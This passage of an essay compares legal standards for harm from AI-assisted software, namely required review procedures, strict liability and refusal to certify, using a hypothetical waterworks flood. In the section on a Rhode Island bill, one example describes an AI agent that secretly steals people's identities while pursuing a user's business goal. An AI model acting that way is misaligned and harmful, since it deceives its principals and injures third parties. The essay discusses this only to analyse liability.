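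The main drawback of this rule is the time it takes. A waterworks with 60 sensors has 1,770 possible pairs, and simulating each pair for two minutes would take 59 hours. The reviewer had only 40 hours for the whole review, so the rule is fair only if reviewers have software that runs these tests automatically.

Brundage and colleagues support a standardised process for auditing AI developers, but would let auditors choose specific methods and change the scope when problems emerge. They would also give auditors some legal protection if they followed best practice. That should attract more people to the work, because careful auditors would have less fear of being held liable for a flaw that nobody could have found.

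The danger is box-ticking, which Brundage and colleagues also warn about. A reviewer could run all 1,770 simulations and barely look at the results, or spend all 40 hours on required steps and ignore suspicious code. Inspection firms could also lobby for steps that are cheap to complete. Weil (2025) objects in *The case for AI liability* that companies have little reason to do more than a regulator requires.

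Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, describe systems that include a human only "to check a box" and aren't built to respect that person's judgement. They want developers to explain publicly, or to an outside reviewer, why their supervision is good enough for the risk. They say that without this explanation, nobody can tell real supervision from "safety-washing".

They also suggest that a regulator could check whether a procedure works by multiplying its rates of coverage, detection and remediation. If a review covers 90% of the code and finds 35% of the flaws there, and the developer fixes 95% of those, the process removes about 30% of all the flaws, which makes it hard to treat a completed checklist as proof of safety.

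Courts can also take a procedure into account when judging negligence. According to a second Lawfare article, they often treat the violation of a safety statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence, and generally treat failure to follow industry standards as strong evidence. But following the procedure doesn't have to be a complete defence, since a court could still fault a reviewer who completed every step and ignored an obvious warning that the steps didn't cover.

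### Liability without fault

Under strict liability, or liability without fault, the software's developer pays for the flood even if the review was perfect. The workers need to prove only that the software left the valve open and that this led to their injuries. The court doesn't need a detection rate, though a licensing board judging the reviewer might.

Weil defends this approach because it works even when people disagree about how dangerous AI is. A regulator has to decide which risks are acceptable before anyone gets hurt, while strict liability makes companies pay for the harm that occurs. It also gives them a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has listed.

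Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, for cases where nobody seems to be at fault. In one example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable business, and the agent secretly steals people's identities. The victims may be unable to name any precaution the developer should have taken. Under the bill, they would have to show that the AI's conduct would be a tort (a legal wrong people can sue over) if a human had done it. If the user and anyone who modified the model were innocent, the developer would pay.

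This approach works well for identity theft but less well for the waterworks, where the human equivalent of the AI is a programmer who overlooked a rare double failure. To decide whether that would be a tort, the court would have to ask what a competent programmer would have noticed, so the standard would again depend on an imagined person.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, avoids this problem in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). The paper summarises the institute's model bill, under which victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect. The bill covers catastrophes, defined as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption to critical infrastructure. The waterworks flood would qualify only if it seriously disrupted the town's water supply.

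The bill applies only to developers of very capable general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it exempts startups and the organisations that deploy the models. These limits protect small firms, but a developer could try to keep a dangerous model just below the computing threshold.

Courts might struggle to impose strict liability without a new law. Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026), by the law professor Deven Desai, compares some AI to blasting with dynamite, for which people are liable even if they take the utmost care. But this rule doesn't apply to common activities. Desai thinks it fits best when a company loses control of an AI that it was supposed to keep isolated. The rule would be much harder to apply to software that many waterworks use.

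Strict liability also gives weak incentives to a company that can't pay for the worst harm it might cause. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The chance is 1% if it spends $10 million on safety and 0.5% if it spends $50 million. The extra $40 million would prevent an average of $1 billion in harm. But the developer can't lose more than its $5 billion, so the extra spending would save it only $25 million on average, and it would have no financial reason to spend the money. Under negligence, the spending could also help persuade a jury that the developer took reasonable care.

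Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* favours strict liability for frontier AI, as for wild animals or dynamite, but accepts that ordinary damages fail for uninsurable risks. It proposes punitive damages when an AI causes a modest accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. If the same flaw could have poisoned the town's water, the developer would pay far more than the cost of the flood. The court would have to estimate how likely the poisoning was, which may be as hard as estimating a detection rate.

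Ramakrishnan also objects that fear of lawsuits discourages developers from testing, because a test can produce evidence against them. Strict liability may make this worse, since a developer gains more by hiding that its software caused an accident. The waterworks developer could keep poor logs, and the workers might then be unable to prove that the software left the valve open. European law partly addresses this. Bauer notes that the revised Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must adopt into national law by 9 December 2026, lets courts presume a defect and a causal link in some cases, including when technical complexity makes proof too difficult.

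Some defenders of strict liability would use it only for certain kinds of harm. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, proposes a federal scheme like workers' compensation, with fixed benefits and no lawsuits over the harms it covers. Other rules would govern financial and legal advice. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, also want different rules for different uses of AI. *Acting with AI* (2026) generally favors examining how people and AI divided the work, but accepts that strict liability compensates victims better when that evidence is unavailable. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) opposes across-the-board strict liability, calling it a "siren song".

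Lawmakers are divided too. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) describes a bill that could make chatbot providers liable even if they took all reasonable care. The bill was still in committee in November. In Europe, the Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability rules in 2025, and Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want new ones. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Green member Kim van Sparrentak compares harmful AI to an exploding phone charger. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replies that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook.

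### Refusal to certify

A financial auditor who can't get enough evidence about a company's accounts can decline to give an opinion on them. If the same rule applied at the waterworks, the reviewer would be at fault for signing the certificate, even though missing this particular flaw was excusable. Suppose the inspection firm had already planted flaws in similar programs, and its reviewers had found only about a third of those that involved combined failures. The reviewer could not then have honestly certified that the software would handle such failures safely.

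Ordinary specialists can prove this breach by stating what the reviewer's tests could establish and comparing that with the certificate. They don't have to understand the flaw or guess how many colleagues would have found it.

Manheim and Homewood support this option by arguing that meaningful supervision isn't always possible. Tests or formal proofs can check code that an AI has changed, but Manheim and Homewood think real-time human oversight isn't meaningful, because even the people who wrote the program often don't understand the effects of a change. They therefore want the developer to make the case that its supervision is sufficient, which would make refusal the default when that case is weak.

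Negligence law also gives refusal some support. In a 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that negligence doesn't work when no known precaution could have prevented the harm. Ramakrishnan replies that a court can find it negligent to release the product at all. Lord Reid made the same point in a 1951 English case, saying that people shouldn't play cricket on a ground if they can't do so without creating a substantial risk. A reviewer who can't tell whether a risk is substantial has a good reason not to certify that it is small.

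But refusing certification can block useful systems. Suppose the old control systems at 100 waterworks cause six floods a year and the new software would cause two. A two-year refusal would lead to eight extra floods. The reviewer who refused would probably escape blame, because nobody could show that the new software would have prevented any particular flood. Reviewers would therefore have a reason to refuse too often. Weil also doubts that regulators can tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones while experts disagree so widely about AI.

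After a refusal, a developer could keep asking other firms until one agreed to sign. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. A public register of refusals would also help, because the next reviewer would know that someone had declined and why.

Software may still be usable when a reviewer refuses to certify it on its own. Manheim and Homewood describe simple limits on automated systems, such as safety cages around industrial robots and fixed dose ranges for medical pumps. A waterworks could fit a mechanical valve that closes when the pressure gets too high, whatever the software does. The reviewer could then test the valve and certify the protected system without vouching for the code.

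Another option combines refusal with strict liability. Ramakrishnan cites a 2016 proposal by Scherer under which developers would ordinarily face strict liability for AI that a dedicated agency had not certified as safe. The waterworks could still use the software, but the developer would pay for any flood it caused. This seems fairer than a ban when the developer could pay for the possible harm. For a catastrophe the developer couldn't afford, the government might need the power to stop a release. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that US Senate negotiators were considering such a power, along with a duty of care for AI companies.

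### If ordinary tools improve

On the waterworks figures, a required procedure is the better standard for finding out whether the reviewer was careless. Suppose careless specialists with ordinary tools would find the flaw 15% of the time and careful ones 35% of the time. A careless specialist is then only 1.3 times as likely to miss it (85% against 65%), so the logs are better evidence of carelessness than the miss is. The best-model standard is worse than either, because under it the 65% of careful specialists who miss the flaw with ordinary tools would be blamed.

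Now suppose that by 2028 the best model from March has become cheap and common, and specialists have learned to use it well. In a similar case that year, careful specialists with ordinary tools would find the flaw 95% of the time, and careless ones would find it 40% of the time.

| | March 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Careful specialists who miss the flaw | 65 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Careless specialists who miss the flaw | 85 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
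| Is a miss a fault, judged by ordinary tools? | No | Yes |
| Better evidence of carelessness | Skipped steps | The miss itself |
| Should a reviewer refuse to certify combined failures? | Yes | Usually not |

In 2028, a careless specialist is 12 times as likely as a careful one to miss the flaw, so the ordinary-tools standard now works better than the procedure. It can identify a reviewer who completed every step without thinking, and it doesn't penalize one who skipped a pointless step but found the flaw. Refusal becomes hard to justify because reviewers can now assess the software.

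In 2026, the injured workers would probably recover nothing from the reviewer under the ordinary-tools standard, so whether they got any compensation could depend on strict liability. In 2028, they could win by proving negligence, and strict liability would mainly save them the expense of proving it.
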